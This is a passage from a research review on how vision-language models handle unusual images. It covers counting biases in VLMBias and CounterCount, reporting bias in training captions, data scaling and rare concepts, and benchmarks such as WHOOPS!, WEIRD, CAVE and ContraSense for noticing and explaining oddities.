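| Optical illusions | 50.87% | 49.05% |
| Patterned grids | 22.44% | 43.45% |
| Average | 17.05% | 75.70% |

The illusions don't belong in the same average as the other six domains, because they came with yes/no questions and half of them were the original illusions, for which the famous answer is right. The models got 78% of the originals and 24% of the altered ones right, which is what we would expect if they mostly gave the famous answer. Across the other six domains, accuracy was 11.4%, and 80.1% of answers were the expected wrong one.

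The perfect score on unaltered images shows that the models had learned the usual number, but it does not show that they could count. A model that has recognised a dog can answer "four" without examining its legs.

Surroundings can mislead a model even when it has memorised nothing about the object. Vo and colleagues invented the patterns in the grids, so the models couldn't have memorised them, yet more than half of the wrong answers gave the number that would have continued the pattern.

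People make similar errors when they have only a glimpse. Vo and colleagues had 78 people count the legs of the same animals. Those who saw each picture for 0.2 seconds were right on 50% of the altered pictures and gave the usual number on 34%. With two seconds, the figures were 94% and 5%. The extra legs were clearly visible, and people relied less on their expectations when they had time to look.

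Two models released later in 2025 did only somewhat better. Grok-4 averaged 17.7% and GPT-5 30.7%. GPT-5 answered 85% of the chess questions correctly but only 5% of the animal questions.

### What triggers the usual answer

Vo and colleagues suspected that a picture's background prompted the usual answer, so they repeated the test without it. All five models improved. Their average accuracy rose by 21.09 points, to 38.14%, and the share of expected wrong answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%.

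The researchers' "background" edits changed more than the scenery. They cut the target out of the photographs. In a related test on animals, they cropped the picture to its lower half, where the legs were. For flags and boards, they redrew the image without its background or made it look substantially different from the original. These edits can remove clues to what the object is as well as where it is. Cropping also makes the counted parts fill more of the picture. The improvement therefore fits the idea that recognising a familiar subject triggers the usual answer, but it doesn't show that scenery alone triggers it.

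Not all the expected wrong answers turned into right ones. Other wrong answers rose from about 7% of the total to about 27%. Once the models stopped giving the usual number, they often miscounted.

Average accuracy also fell by 4.5 points when Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above the picture. Putting the name in the question lowered accuracy by a similar amount for the two models they tested, but more than half of that drop came from the chess questions. The name made no difference on the animal questions, perhaps because accuracy was already close to zero.

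### Is counting itself the problem?

One objection is that VLMs are bad at counting anyway, and some of the VLMBias results support it. The models were right on 18% of shoe logos but on fewer than 1% of car logos, which take up much less of the picture. They also scored zero on Go boards, which normally have 19 lines each way.

The high share of expected answers doesn't fully answer this objection. Most of the edits changed a count by one, so the usual number was also the nearest wrong number. A model that missed one of five legs when counting would answer "four", and so would a model that ignored the image and gave the usual number.

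Vo and colleagues also placed the original and altered animals side by side and asked whether they had the same number of legs. Answering doesn't require an exact count, but the models gave the correct answer, "no", only 12% of the time. They might still have missed the extra leg for reasons unrelated to expectation.

Models trained to point at objects provide better evidence. Moondream-2B, a tiny model by current standards, marks each item it finds, and Vo and colleagues counted the marks. The counts were right for 74% of the altered animals, compared with 2% for the five large models. So a VLM can count these legs, at least if it is trained to locate each one. But Moondream-2B got none of the patterned grids right, so the objection may still hold for other parts of the benchmark.

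### A test with small numbers

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) separates the two explanations better. It uses 554 pairs of images, one normal and one with a changed number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears or a giraffe with five heads. Most of the part counts are small, and many were changed by more than one. It also marks the region of each altered image that contains the parts to be counted.

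They tested sixteen models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, with reasoning switched off. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones. Gemma-4-31B had the best reported score on the altered images, 64.6%. Sonnet 5 had the highest score on the normal images, 96.9%, but got 47.5% on the altered ones.

Each question had four options: the true number, the usual number and two others. A model that picked wrong options at random would choose the usual number in a third of its errors, but the usual number accounted for 77% of the models' errors. When the true and usual numbers differed by more than one, one of the other options lay between them, so a model that merely undercounted had a closer wrong answer available. The models gave the usual number about as often when they had to supply their own answers, so the options didn't cause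 this pattern.

People scored 98.9% on the normal images and 97.5% on the altered ones, so the pictures were clear. These scores slightly overstate how well an ordinary viewer would do, because each answer was a majority vote of 25 people who had already passed a trial in which six of the ten images were altered.

Counting difficulty still mattered, as accuracy on altered images fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more. But the models also did poorly when the answer was zero or one, which should be the easiest numbers to count. Most of those images had parts removed, and after a removal the models gave the usual number about two thirds of the time, compared with 22 to 36% after an addition. An inability to count high numbers can't explain errors such as reporting ears on an animal that has none.

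Some of the errors on missing parts may have a more reasonable explanation. A photograph of an ordinary dog can hide one of its legs, so three visible legs are weaker evidence of a three-legged dog than five visible legs are of a five-legged one. The models were also asked how many legs the dog has, not how many are visible. But people who saw the same pictures were almost always right, so the models still relied too much on what is typical.

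Accuracy varied widely by category. On insects and other crawling creatures, the models were right 20% of the time and gave the usual number 73% of the time. On buildings, they were right 82% of the time and gave the usual number 9% of the time. The expectation was probably weaker for buildings, since a cottage with three chimneys isn't very surprising. Crawling creatures also tend to have more parts to count, so expectation may not explain the whole gap.

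Some of the failures in VLMBias were probably ordinary counting errors. Models got 9% of its altered flags right, compared with 78% in the later CounterCount. Newer models account for some of this difference, but the tasks also differed. VLMBias changed one star or stripe on a flag and had models count all of them, whereas CounterCount's example is a Japanese flag with two red circles instead of one.

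### Blurring everything except the evidence

Alzahrani and colleagues used the marked regions to test the trigger more precisely, keeping the counted parts sharp and blurring everything else, including the rest of the animal or object. Accuracy on altered images rose by 4.3 points, and the share of usual answers fell by 4.8 points. So recognising the subject seems to cause some of the errors, but the gain was much smaller than the 21 points in VLMBias. Blurring can't fully hide what the subject is, since a sharp leg or feather still suggests a bird. Unlike cropping, it also leaves the counted parts the same size, which may account for some of the difference.

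Replacing "this parrot" with "this animal" in the question made almost no difference. Alzahrani and colleagues concluded that the expectation had to originate in vision, not in language alone. The result shows that the picture is enough to trigger the expectation. But a model could recognise the parrot from the picture and then use a fact about parrots learned from text, so the stored number need not be visual.

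The researchers also measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each part of its input when answering. In two models, the marked region received 35% and 20% more attention before correct answers than before wrong ones. The extra attention could be a side effect of whatever made the answers correct, so the researchers raised the region's weight directly. Across fourteen open models, accuracy on altered images rose by an average of 3.3 points. This small gain is probably an overestimate, because they tried twelve settings for each model and reported the best.

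## What training captions leave out, and whether more data supplies it

The models in these tests had learned how many legs a dog has, but probably not from captions, because people who describe a photograph of a dog seldom mention that it has four legs. Training text contains what people chose to write down, which can differ greatly from what usually happens.

### Murder and breathing

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) uses the term reporting bias for the gap between how often things occur and how often people mention them. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 0.7 million. Phrases such as "my eyes" or "her eyes" were about 390 times as common as the same phrases with "spleen".

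According to official figures, the United States had about 101,000 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006, but the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes. The text wasn't limited to the United States or to 2006, but that could hardly explain so large a gap.

Gordon and Van Durme attribute the bias to two habits. People leave out what their readers already know, following the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity (say as much as the listener needs, and no more). They also write about what interests them. So they mention "a blue pencil" but not "a yellow pencil". People may still leave out an unusual detail if it isn't interesting, such as a scratch on someone's left bicep.

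Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) report in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that "green banana" is a more common phrase than "yellow banana". Language models can pick up such distortions. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) collected people's judgments of the colours of 521 common objects. Language models' answers matched the skewed text more closely than they matched people's judgments, though training on images as well reduced the problem. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022) reports that very large models trained only on text later overcame some of this bias. People who rely on descriptions can be affected too. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites evidence that blind people's beliefs about animals' colours are consistent with the fact that sighted people say little about those colours.

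### What reporting bias predicts for odd pictures

Suppose a training set has 900 photographs of yellow bananas and 100 of green ones, and the captions mention the colour for 3% of the yellow bananas and 60% of the green ones. The set then contains 27 captions with "yellow banana" and 60 with "green banana", although yellow bananas are nine times as common. A language prior learned from these captions would favour "green".

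A caption generator also has the picture, so if it can tell the colours apart, it will learn to mention green 60% of the time and yellow 3% of the time, much as a person would. Over-reporting helps with this kind of oddity because the unusual word turns up far more often than the unusual thing. But it may also make oddities harder to notice. *Event knowledge in large language models* argues that the attention people give to rare, newsworthy events makes likely and unlikely events harder to tell apart.

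The other 913 captions in the example don't mention colour. That matters little for "yellow", which a model can also learn from captions about taxis and raincoats. Omissions matter more for a three-legged peacock, because captions of ordinary peacocks don't give the number of legs and so can't teach a model to connect a number with what it sees.

We therefore expect models to do better on oddities that can be described with a common word for something visible, such as a colour, than on those that need a number, a position or a statement that something is missing. The errors on extra legs and missing wheels fit this prediction. But those pictures also contradicted strong expectations, which could have caused the errors even if there were no shortage of relevant captions.

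### Position, number, negation and time

Kamath and colleagues identified four kinds of information that nearly everyone omits from captions, and used Grice's maxims to explain each omission. Someone who sees a cat beside a dog will usually write "a cat and a dog". Writing "a cat left of a dog" takes longer, gives the cat undue importance and leaves it unclear whose left is meant. Someone who sees six cats can write "a group of cats" without counting them, and few readers need the number. Nobody writes "there are no parrots" under a picture of a cat and a dog. A caption for a boy throwing a ball won't add that the ball will fall, because readers know that.

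Some of these reasons don't apply when the scene is odd. A skateboard's missing wheels are worth mentioning because people expect a skateboard to have wheels. But a model has to learn what "no wheels" looks like from captions that rarely contain negation.

Kamath and colleagues measured how rare this information is by searching four collections for key phrases. The collections were LAION-2B, which pairs about two billion web images with text from their web pages; MSCOCO (COCO), which has captions written by people; and the training sets of the open VLMs LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo. For each kind of information in each collection, the researchers read 100 matches and estimated how many described something visible in the picture. "Jeans under $25", for instance, contains "under" but doesn't describe position.

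| Collection | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 0.1% (0.3%) | 1.7% (8.8%) | 0.1% (0.8%) | 0.2% (0.9%) |
| COCO | 3.7% (3.7%) | 10.4% (10.8%) | 0.1% (0.2%) | 0.1% (0.2%) |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4.7% (5.8%) | 6.0% (12.4%) | 1.4% (5.2%) | 0.6% (1.7%) |
| Molmo | 2.2% (3.3%) | 16.8% (28.8%) | 3.2% (6.0%) | 0.3% (2.9%) |

*Estimated share of the text that really contains each kind of information, with the share matching a key phrase in brackets.*

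The word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION captions, about thirty times the 0.1% estimated for position. But 0.1% of two billion captions is still two million, so examples are scarce only in relative terms. The estimate covers only four phrases: "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of". A caption with "behind" or "next to" wouldn't count. Kamath and colleagues excluded "on" by itself because web captions mostly use it in phrases such as "on sale".

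Some of the omissions resulted from instructions. COCO told its annotators not to describe what might have happened before or after the picture, which helps explain its low figure for time. Annotators do supply the missing information when asked. Much of LLaVA-1.5's text came from GPT-4, and many of its matches were wrong, such as "left of" for an object on the right. Machine-written captions can therefore add spatial words without adding much correct spatial information.

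### Four tests

Kamath and colleagues then tested whether models had learned these things anyway. Each test asked about a picture:

- position: whether one household object is on, under, left of or right of another (412 pictures)
- number: how many objects there are, from two to ten (507)
- negation: which of four captions of the form "a photo of a [thing] that is not [property]" is true (800)
- time: whether the picture shows the moment before or after an event (200).

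Some of the models were versions of CLIP, which matches images to captions rather than writing them. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and training makes the vectors of an image and its own caption more similar than those of mismatched pairs. It answers a multiple-choice question by picking the caption whose vector is most similar to the image's. Many VLMs, including LLaVA, use CLIP's image encoder.

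| Model | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 11.1% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 26.0% | 60.0% | 13.2% | 59.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 61.7% | 48.9% | 28.4% | 74.5% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6% | 83.8% | 41.3% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 98.3% | 85.8% | 56.1% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 91.5% | 90.9% | 22.2% | 95.0% |
| o1 | 97.6% | 88.2% | 64.7% | 97.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.4% | 92.3% | 42.0% | 83.5% |
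| People | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The ten models with open training data scored an average of 54 points below people. The gap averaged about 64 points for the six versions of CLIP and about 40 for the four models that can write. The 40-point gap is more relevant to captioning.

CLIP did worse than chance on negation because it ignored the word "not". It matched a picture of a red car to "a car that is not red" because the caption contained both "car" and "red". Its negation score was roughly 100 minus its score for recognising the properties.

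The closed models came close to people on several tests. All but the small Claude 3 Haiku scored above 91% on position. Negation remained difficult for them. The best, o1, scored 64.7%, and GPT-4o scored below chance. Qwen2-VL, whose weights are public but whose full training data are not, scored 98.3% on position with only about seven billion parameters, so a model doesn't need to be huge to learn "left of". Since the developers don't disclose their data, we can't tell whether these models improved because they had more data or because their examples were carefully chosen. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

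### More of the same captions

To find out whether quantity alone would help, Kamath and colleagues compared 32 CLIP models. The training sets ranged from 80 million to 2 billion pairs, and the models also differed in size and length of training. On ImageNet, a standard test of naming the main object in a photograph, errors fell steeply as computing power grew. Results on the four new tests were much less encouraging:

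- position: no improvement, with scores too scattered for a good fit
- number: some improvement, but reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computing
- negation: very slight improvement, with the error rate still around 87%
- time: no improvement.

Captions from other languages didn't help much either. A CLIP model whose training included foreign captions translated into English scored lower than the ordinary version on position, number and time, though 4 points higher on negation. Kamath and colleagues concluded that speakers of all these languages omit the same things. The evidence is indirect, because it comes from one model's scores and not from a count of what the foreign captions contain. The largest drop, 20 points on number, may also be misleading, because the pictures in that test came from LAION and the ordinary model may have trained on them.

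The researchers warn that scaling laws are a hypothesis and could fail at much larger scales. The curves also may not apply to caption generators, because CLIP only has to match each picture with the right caption from a batch. If just one caption in the batch mentions a cat and a dog, CLIP can find it without using the words "left of". Kamath and colleagues note that this lets CLIP ignore such phrases even when they occur. Training penalizes a caption generator for every word it predicts badly, including "left", so it may learn more from the same captions. The researchers didn't run equivalent experiments on models that generate text, but they did test two sizes of LLaVA-1.5. The larger one did far better on position (61.7% against 37.6%) but about the same or worse on the rest.

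The curves are good evidence that more web captions won't teach CLIP these skills at any practical scale. They are weaker evidence about caption generators, though a VLM built on CLIP's image encoder may have the same gaps.

### Rare things

More data does help models recognise rare objects, but slowly. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, appeared in five training collections. To link those counts with performance, they counted a concept only when it was in the caption and an image tagger also found it in the picture. Across ten CLIP models, accuracy followed a pattern of roughly this form:

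accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(frequency)

Here a and b are constants for a given model and test. Each tenfold increase in frequency adds about b points. If b were 10 (an invented value), going from 1,000 examples to 10,000 would add 10 points, and the next 10 points would take another 90,000 examples. Quality scores for 24 image generators followed a similar pattern.

Udandarao and colleagues tested whether the pattern arises because common concepts have more training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures. They removed the 50 million examples most similar to the test pictures from a collection of 200 million. Accuracy dropped substantially, but the pattern remained. It also appeared in models trained entirely on synthetic images and captions.

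More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the collections, and mostly the same ones were rare in each. The researchers built a test called *Let It Wag!* from pictures of 290 of the rarest, such as eggnog and the wormsnake. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, though the gap was smaller for more capable models. Part of the gap may come from subjects that look alike, since a wormsnake is hard to tell from other small snakes however many pictures a model has seen.

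Later experiments gave better evidence that frequency is a cause by changing it directly. In *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) grouped similar training images into clusters and drew from each cluster in proportion to its size raised to the power 0.2. Under this rule, a cluster of a million pictures supplies only about four times as many examples as a cluster of a thousand, instead of the usual 1,000 times as many. With the same amount of training, accuracy on *Let It Wag!* rose from 36.2% to 46.5%, and accuracy on ImageNet rose by 3 points. The small clusters gained because their pictures were repeated, without any new ones being added, so some of the weakness on rare things comes from how seldom a model trains on the examples it already has. In *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image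 Pretraining*, Ghosh, Udandarao and colleagues (2026) also report strong results on rare concepts from choosing training batches by their content.

More data can also help. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, compared ten passes through 10 billion image–text pairs with one pass through 100 billion. Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed, but accuracy at guessing where photographs of household items came from rose from 35.9% to 41.7%, and results improved for languages with little text on the web. Telugu, one of these languages, makes up less than 0.04% of the web, a smaller share than spatial phrases have in LAION. Rarity alone therefore can't explain why more data failed to teach CLIP about position. The explanation is probably that CLIP can usually match an English caption to its image without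 learning "left of". Matching a Telugu caption requires a model to learn some Telugu.

Most of this work concerns objects. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) extends it to emotions, reporting that two VLMs' accuracy in recognizing an emotion was linked to how often its name appears in Google Books.

### New combinations of common things

A model may need no pictures of walruses in jungles, provided that it has learned walruses and jungles separately.

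Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, worked out when this is possible. Suppose a model represents each picture by adding one vector for the animal to another for the setting. Then

walrus in jungle = walrus on ice + dog in jungle − dog on ice

because the dog and the ice cancel out. The model can work out the new combination from three that it has seen. Uselis and colleagues proved that, with additive vectors that are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to learn all the others. With ten animals and ten settings, that means 20 combinations out of 100.

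Real models only partly meet this condition. Networks trained from scratch on simple images were still 60 to 80% less accurate on new combinations than on familiar ones, even with four times as many pictures of the familiar combinations. Training on more combinations helped, but the additive structure became strong only after the networks had seen about three quarters of the possible combinations. CLIP and another pretrained model had some of this structure, scoring above 90% on new combinations for some properties but much lower for others.

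Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, found more encouraging results with real photographs. They picked out test examples whose objects had never all appeared together in a model's training data. When CLIP had to find the picture that matched a caption, it did about as well on these as on familiar combinations. The researchers could predict its success from the geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies:

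f = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a model has seen a million jungles and 10,000 walruses. The geometric mean is 100,000. If the animal were one the model had seen only 100 times, the mean would fall to 10,000. A rare part therefore lowers the mean for any combination that includes it, and more examples of that part should help in every setting.

But these combinations were new only in a limited sense. They came from ordinary photographs, so they were all plausible. A kitchen scene with six objects counts as new if those six never appeared together, even if every pair of them did.

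In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (2025) measured how much more often two words shared a caption than chance would predict. They then generated 200,000 pictures of paired objects and had CLIP name one object in each. Accuracy was 14 points lower for the 5% of pairs that co-occurred least than for the 5% that co-occurred most. The image generator may have drawn unusual pairs badly, but accuracy also fell by up to 10 points when they pasted a small picture of an unrelated object into real photographs.

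Larger CLIP models narrowed the gap only from 14.8 to 13.4 points, which doesn't show whether larger VLMs rely less on their priors. LLaVA, which uses CLIP as its image encoder, scored about 15 points lower on questions whose words rarely occur together. That comparison is less controlled, because such questions may be harder for other reasons. Overall, an unusual pairing makes common objects harder to recognise, but CLIP still recognises many of them.

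A model can recognise every part of a scene and still caption it wrongly. Wiedemer and colleagues studied only which objects were present, and they caution that matching properties to the right objects may be less predictable. The same caution applies to relations between objects. "A dog riding a walrus" and "a walrus riding a dog" have the same parts, so a model can't use the frequencies of those parts to determine which caption is true.

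## Describing an odd scene, noticing that it is odd, and explaining why

Describing a scene, noticing that it is odd and explaining why it is odd are three different tasks. A caption generator could correctly write "a walrus riding a dog" without detecting anything unusual. One WHOOPS! picture shows a panda fishing for salmon. "A panda bear fishing for a salmon in the river" is an adequate caption. Noticing the oddity means judging that something is wrong with the scene. Bitton-Guetta and colleagues explain that the scene is odd because pandas live in Chinese bamboo forests, eat almost nothing but bamboo and, unlike grizzly bears, don't hunt salmon.

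A person who knows nothing about pandas could write the caption without noticing anything odd. Someone who missed the oddity might still be able to explain it once a friend pointed it out. Strictly, a caption generator only needs to describe the scene, since a blind reader can work out the rest from an accurate caption. But noticing the oddity helps it choose what to mention. For example, "a bear in a river" is accurate but omits what makes the picture interesting.

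### Making the WHOOPS! pictures

Bitton-Guetta and colleagues recruited 30 designers, who worked with image generators such as Midjourney. Each designer began with a plausible scene containing two things that go together, such as Albert Einstein holding a notebook, and then replaced one of them, in this case with a smartphone. A finished picture took about 25 attempts. The designer had to make sure that it contained no second oddity and that three other people could see what was wrong with it. The 500 pictures break 26 kinds of expectation, including expectations about physics, diet and history. (The same pictures later supplied WHOOPS-AHA!, a test of conflicts between a picture and a model's knowledge.)

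There are four tasks:

- explanation: say in one sentence what makes the picture odd, with a preliminary test of telling odd pictures from normal ones
- captioning: describe the picture, including both of the things that don't belong together
- matching: rank a detailed caption above a vaguer one that is also true
- question answering: answer questions such as "Where are the two walruses swimming?"

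For the preliminary test, the team made normal versions, such as Einstein with his notebook, of 100 weird pictures. Three people labelled each picture as weird or normal, and their majority vote was right 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All three agreed on only 70% of the pictures, so individuals sometimes missed an oddity or saw one that wasn't there. Other people rated 95% of people's explanations acceptable. These scores are high partly because the designers had already discarded pictures that confused people.

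### Separating bad descriptions from bad reasoning

Bitton-Guetta and colleagues mainly tested BLIP-2, both as released and after fine-tuning it on part of WHOOPS!. They also tried a two-step system in which BLIP-2 captioned the picture and GPT-3, a language model that could not see it, used the caption to identify and explain what was odd. Finally, they gave GPT-3 a caption written by a person.

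| System | Told odd from normal | Explained acceptably |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 as released | 50% | 0% |
| BLIP-2 after tuning | 73% | 27% |
| BLIP-2's caption, then GPT-3 | 59% | 33% |
| Human caption, then GPT-3 | 74% | 68% |
| People | 92% | 95% |

The tuned BLIP-2 was much better than the two-step system at telling odd pictures from normal ones, but slightly worse at explaining why they were odd.

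GPT-3 can fail to explain a picture because the caption left out or misreported the oddity, or because GPT-3 couldn't work out what was wrong with the scene. Using a human caption largely removes the first cause, and it raised the score from 33% to 68%. This suggests that bad descriptions caused about 35 points of the 62-point gap between the two-step system and people, and bad reasoning caused the other 27.

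A separate check supports the first half of that reading. People judged BLIP-2's captions correct for 49% of the odd pictures, but for 89% of both the normal versions and similar real photographs, so the errors came from the oddity of the scenes, not from the images being artificial. If GPT-3 could explain 68% of the correctly captioned pictures and none of the others, it would explain 0.49 × 0.68, or 33%, of all the odd pictures, which matches the observed figure. The exact match is partly luck, because the caption check covered only 100 of the odd pictures, but a close match is what we would expect if most failures began with the caption.

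The "bad reasoning" half is less certain. Bitton-Guetta and colleagues later replaced GPT-3 with other language models and had GPT-4 rate the explanations. With human-written captions, GPT-3 scored 70%, GPT-4 69%, and the smallest Llama 2 model, with seven billion parameters, 71%. If poor reasoning were limiting the scores, a model that reasons better should have scored higher.

Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the captions. People saw the picture, whereas a one-sentence caption can omit a detail that the explanation needs. One WHOOPS! picture shows the *Girl with a Pearl Earring* wearing a golden hoop, and a caption that mentioned only a girl with a hoop earring would not be enough to explain why the picture is odd. The ratings are also imperfect. GPT-4 agreed with human raters on 81% of GPT-3's explanations from human captions, and it did not rate people's own explanations,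 so the highest achievable score is unknown.

The person who writes a caption also does some of the noticing. For example, someone who writes "panda" instead of "bear" has already picked out the detail that matters. The rise from 33% to 68% therefore reflects both the benefit of a correct description and the benefit of knowing what to mention.

### A matching test that didn't need the picture

In the matching task, a model might have to rank "A panda hunting for salmon" above "A bear hunting for fish", though both are true of the picture. Bitton-Guetta and colleagues expected language priors to make this harder, because a language model that wasn't shown the picture rated the vaguer caption as more likely 85% of the time.

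The tuned BLIP-2 ranked the captions correctly 84% of the time. But another copy scored 94% when trained and tested on blank images, with every pixel set to the same average value. It had probably learned that the more detailed caption was always correct. Bitton-Guetta and colleagues therefore recommend the matching task only for models that haven't trained on it. The best of those, BLIP, scored 77%.

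The same blind model did badly on the other two tasks, which did require the image. It scored 24% on the questions, against 57% for the best model with pictures, and its captions had almost nothing in common with human ones. Captioning had a different problem in its scoring. Before tuning, BLIP-2 scored a fairly high 120 on the word-overlap measure CIDEr, although people judged only about half of its captions correct.

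### Contradictions as a sign of oddity

A model that doesn't report an oddity may still betray it. Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Fight Hallucinations, Use Them*, started from the observation that VLMs tend to make false statements about odd pictures. Some of those statements should contradict the true ones. Their method has four steps:

1. LLaVA-1.6 writes five different one-sentence facts about the picture.
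2. A second model takes the facts two at a time and estimates how likely it is that one implies the other and that one contradicts the other.
3. A formula turns the estimates into a score for each pair.
4. An algorithm sorts the pair scores into a high group and a low group, and the average of the low group becomes the picture's score. A low score marks the picture as odd.

The formula for facts a and b is

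score(a, b) = 1.75 × P(a implies b) − 2 × P(a contradicts b)

and the method adds the score for the reverse order, since "a camel is standing on sand" implies "this is a camel" but not the other way round. The team chose the two weights on part of the data and tested them on the rest.

For a picture of a two-headed camel, LLaVA's statements included "The camel is in the desert", "The camels are standing in the desert" and a correct description of a digitally manipulated camel with two heads. The statements were inconsistent about whether there was one camel or two, and the correct description doesn't fit well with the others.

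On 102 pairs of odd and normal pictures from WHOOPS!, the method was right 72.55% of the time. When the researchers asked the same LLaVA model directly whether each picture was unusual, it was right 52.45% of the time, barely better than guessing. So LLaVA's descriptions contained information about the oddity that its direct answers didn't reflect.

The true advantage is probably smaller than 20 points. Rykov and colleagues tried three ways of combining the scores, each with three sizes of the second model, and the other eight combinations scored only 55 to 64%. The method may also have detected something besides contradictions. LLaVA sometimes described odd pictures with words such as "digital" or "rendering", and the method labelled 76% of those pictures odd.

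The method also depends on the model giving inconsistent descriptions. A model that wrongly puts the skates on an ice rink five times out of five doesn't contradict itself, and neither does one that correctly puts them on a wooden floor every time. As descriptions improve, contradictions should become less useful for finding odd pictures.

### WEIRD and a classifier that reads the descriptions

In *Through the Looking Glass* (2025), Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues replaced the contradiction scores with a small trained classifier. The classifier turns each of LLaVA's statements into a vector, gives more weight to those that seem most telling, and estimates the probability that the scene violates common sense. For a picture of a man vacuuming a beach, it gave a high weight to the statement about using a vacuum cleaner on the beach and a low weight to the statement that the vacuum cleaner was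 silver. Unlike the contradiction method, the classifier can therefore flag an odd scene that LLaVA has described correctly.

The team also built a larger test set called WEIRD. They showed GPT-4o samples of normal and odd captions from WHOOPS! and had it write new ones, which the image generator DALL-E 3 turned into pictures. They added new captions that passed inspection to the samples for the next round. Of 2,000 candidates, 824 passed a manual check.

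| | WHOOPS! pairs | WEIRD |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 13B, asked directly | 56.4% | 58.4% |
| Classifier reading LLaVA's statements | 73.5% | 87.6% |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 79.9% | 81.6% |
| People | 92.0% | 82.2% |

The classifier beat people on WEIRD, but this doesn't show that it notices oddities better. GPT-4o judged which captions were odd, and a classifier trained on part of the set can learn patterns in GPT-4o's labels. When Rykov and colleagues trained it only on WHOOPS!, its accuracy on WEIRD fell to 83%, about the same as people's. On WHOOPS!, where people agreed much better with the labels, it was 18 points behind them. People scored slightly higher, 85%, in *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures* (Chervyakov, Isaeva and colleagues, 2025), which used 814 WEIRD pictures in a Russian test.

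A third classifier used the internal activity of the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA instead of its statements. It scored 73.5% on WHOOPS! and 85.3% on WEIRD, far higher than the model scored when answering directly. The model apparently contained the information needed to notice that a scene is odd, but made little use of it when answering.

### Explaining what the model failed to notice

The best evidence that noticing an oddity and explaining it are separate abilities comes from real photographs. *CAVE* (Bhagwatkar, Montariol and colleagues, 2025) uses 361 pictures from four Reddit forums about confusing, irritating or unsafe things, and 309 of them contain at least one oddity. Eight models had to find and describe any oddities. The researchers scored them with F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the real oddities and reports few false ones.

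With a plain prompt, the models averaged 37 out of 100, and GPT-4o did best with 51. More elaborate prompts raised GPT-4o's score to 57 at most. When told what the oddity was and asked why it was odd, the models were right 81 to 91% of the time.

An F1 score and a percentage of right answers aren't on the same scale, so the size of that gap means little. A comparison within GPT-4o's results is more useful. It explained 91% of the oddities it had found on its own and 85% of those it had missed. A lack of knowledge can't account for most of the misses if the model could explain nearly all of them afterwards. (A description of an oddity does give away much of the explanation, though. A model that reads "one chair is missing" has only to add that a chair should be there.)

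The gap between detecting an oddity and explaining it was clearest for missing objects. They were among the hardest oddities to detect, with a score of 28, but models could explain 95% of them. The low detection score fits the prediction from reporting bias, since captions rarely mention what is absent.

GPT-4o could also explain an oddity without being able to locate it. Bhagwatkar and colleagues gave it a description of each oddity and asked it to draw a box around the oddity in the picture. Only 22% of its boxes overlapped the correct area by at least a tenth, measured as the shared area divided by the total area of the two boxes. Half of the oddities filled less than about a sixth of the picture, whereas the oddity in a WHOOPS! picture is the main subject.

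Models can also raise false alarms, reporting something odd in a normal scene. GPT-4o reported a missing chair in a room where every place had one. Another model flagged as odd the star that marks the ground floor beside an elevator button. The researchers examined 86 of GPT-4o's false alarms and traced 44% to misreading the picture, 49% to faulty reasoning about what is normal, and the rest to both.

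### Five kinds of oddity

ContraSense, which Lin and colleagues released in November 2026, has more pictures than WHOOPS!, with six multiple-choice questions about each one. It includes the boat in a bathroom and the black banana. GPT-4.1 wrote the questions, along with captions that broke common sense in at least one of five ways. An image generator drew the scenes, and five people removed or corrected the faulty ones. From 18,000 candidates, they kept 783 pictures, for a total of 4,698 questions.

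The questions cover the kind of object, its colour, how many there are, how two objects relate, whether an object is counterintuitive, and which of five descriptions captures the main oddity. The first four test whether a model can describe the scene, and the last two come closer to testing whether it notices that the scene is odd. None requires it to explain why.

A picture's score is the lowest of its six marks:

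score = min(p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄, p₅, p₆)

Each p is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the model passes a picture only if it answers all six questions correctly. A model that answered each question correctly 92% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only about 61% of the pictures (0.92⁶).

People scored 96.04% on the benchmark. GPT-4.1, the best of the eight models tested, scored 60.03%, compared with its 86.08% on a set of normal pictures. Although the benchmark is new, all eight models date from 2025 or earlier.

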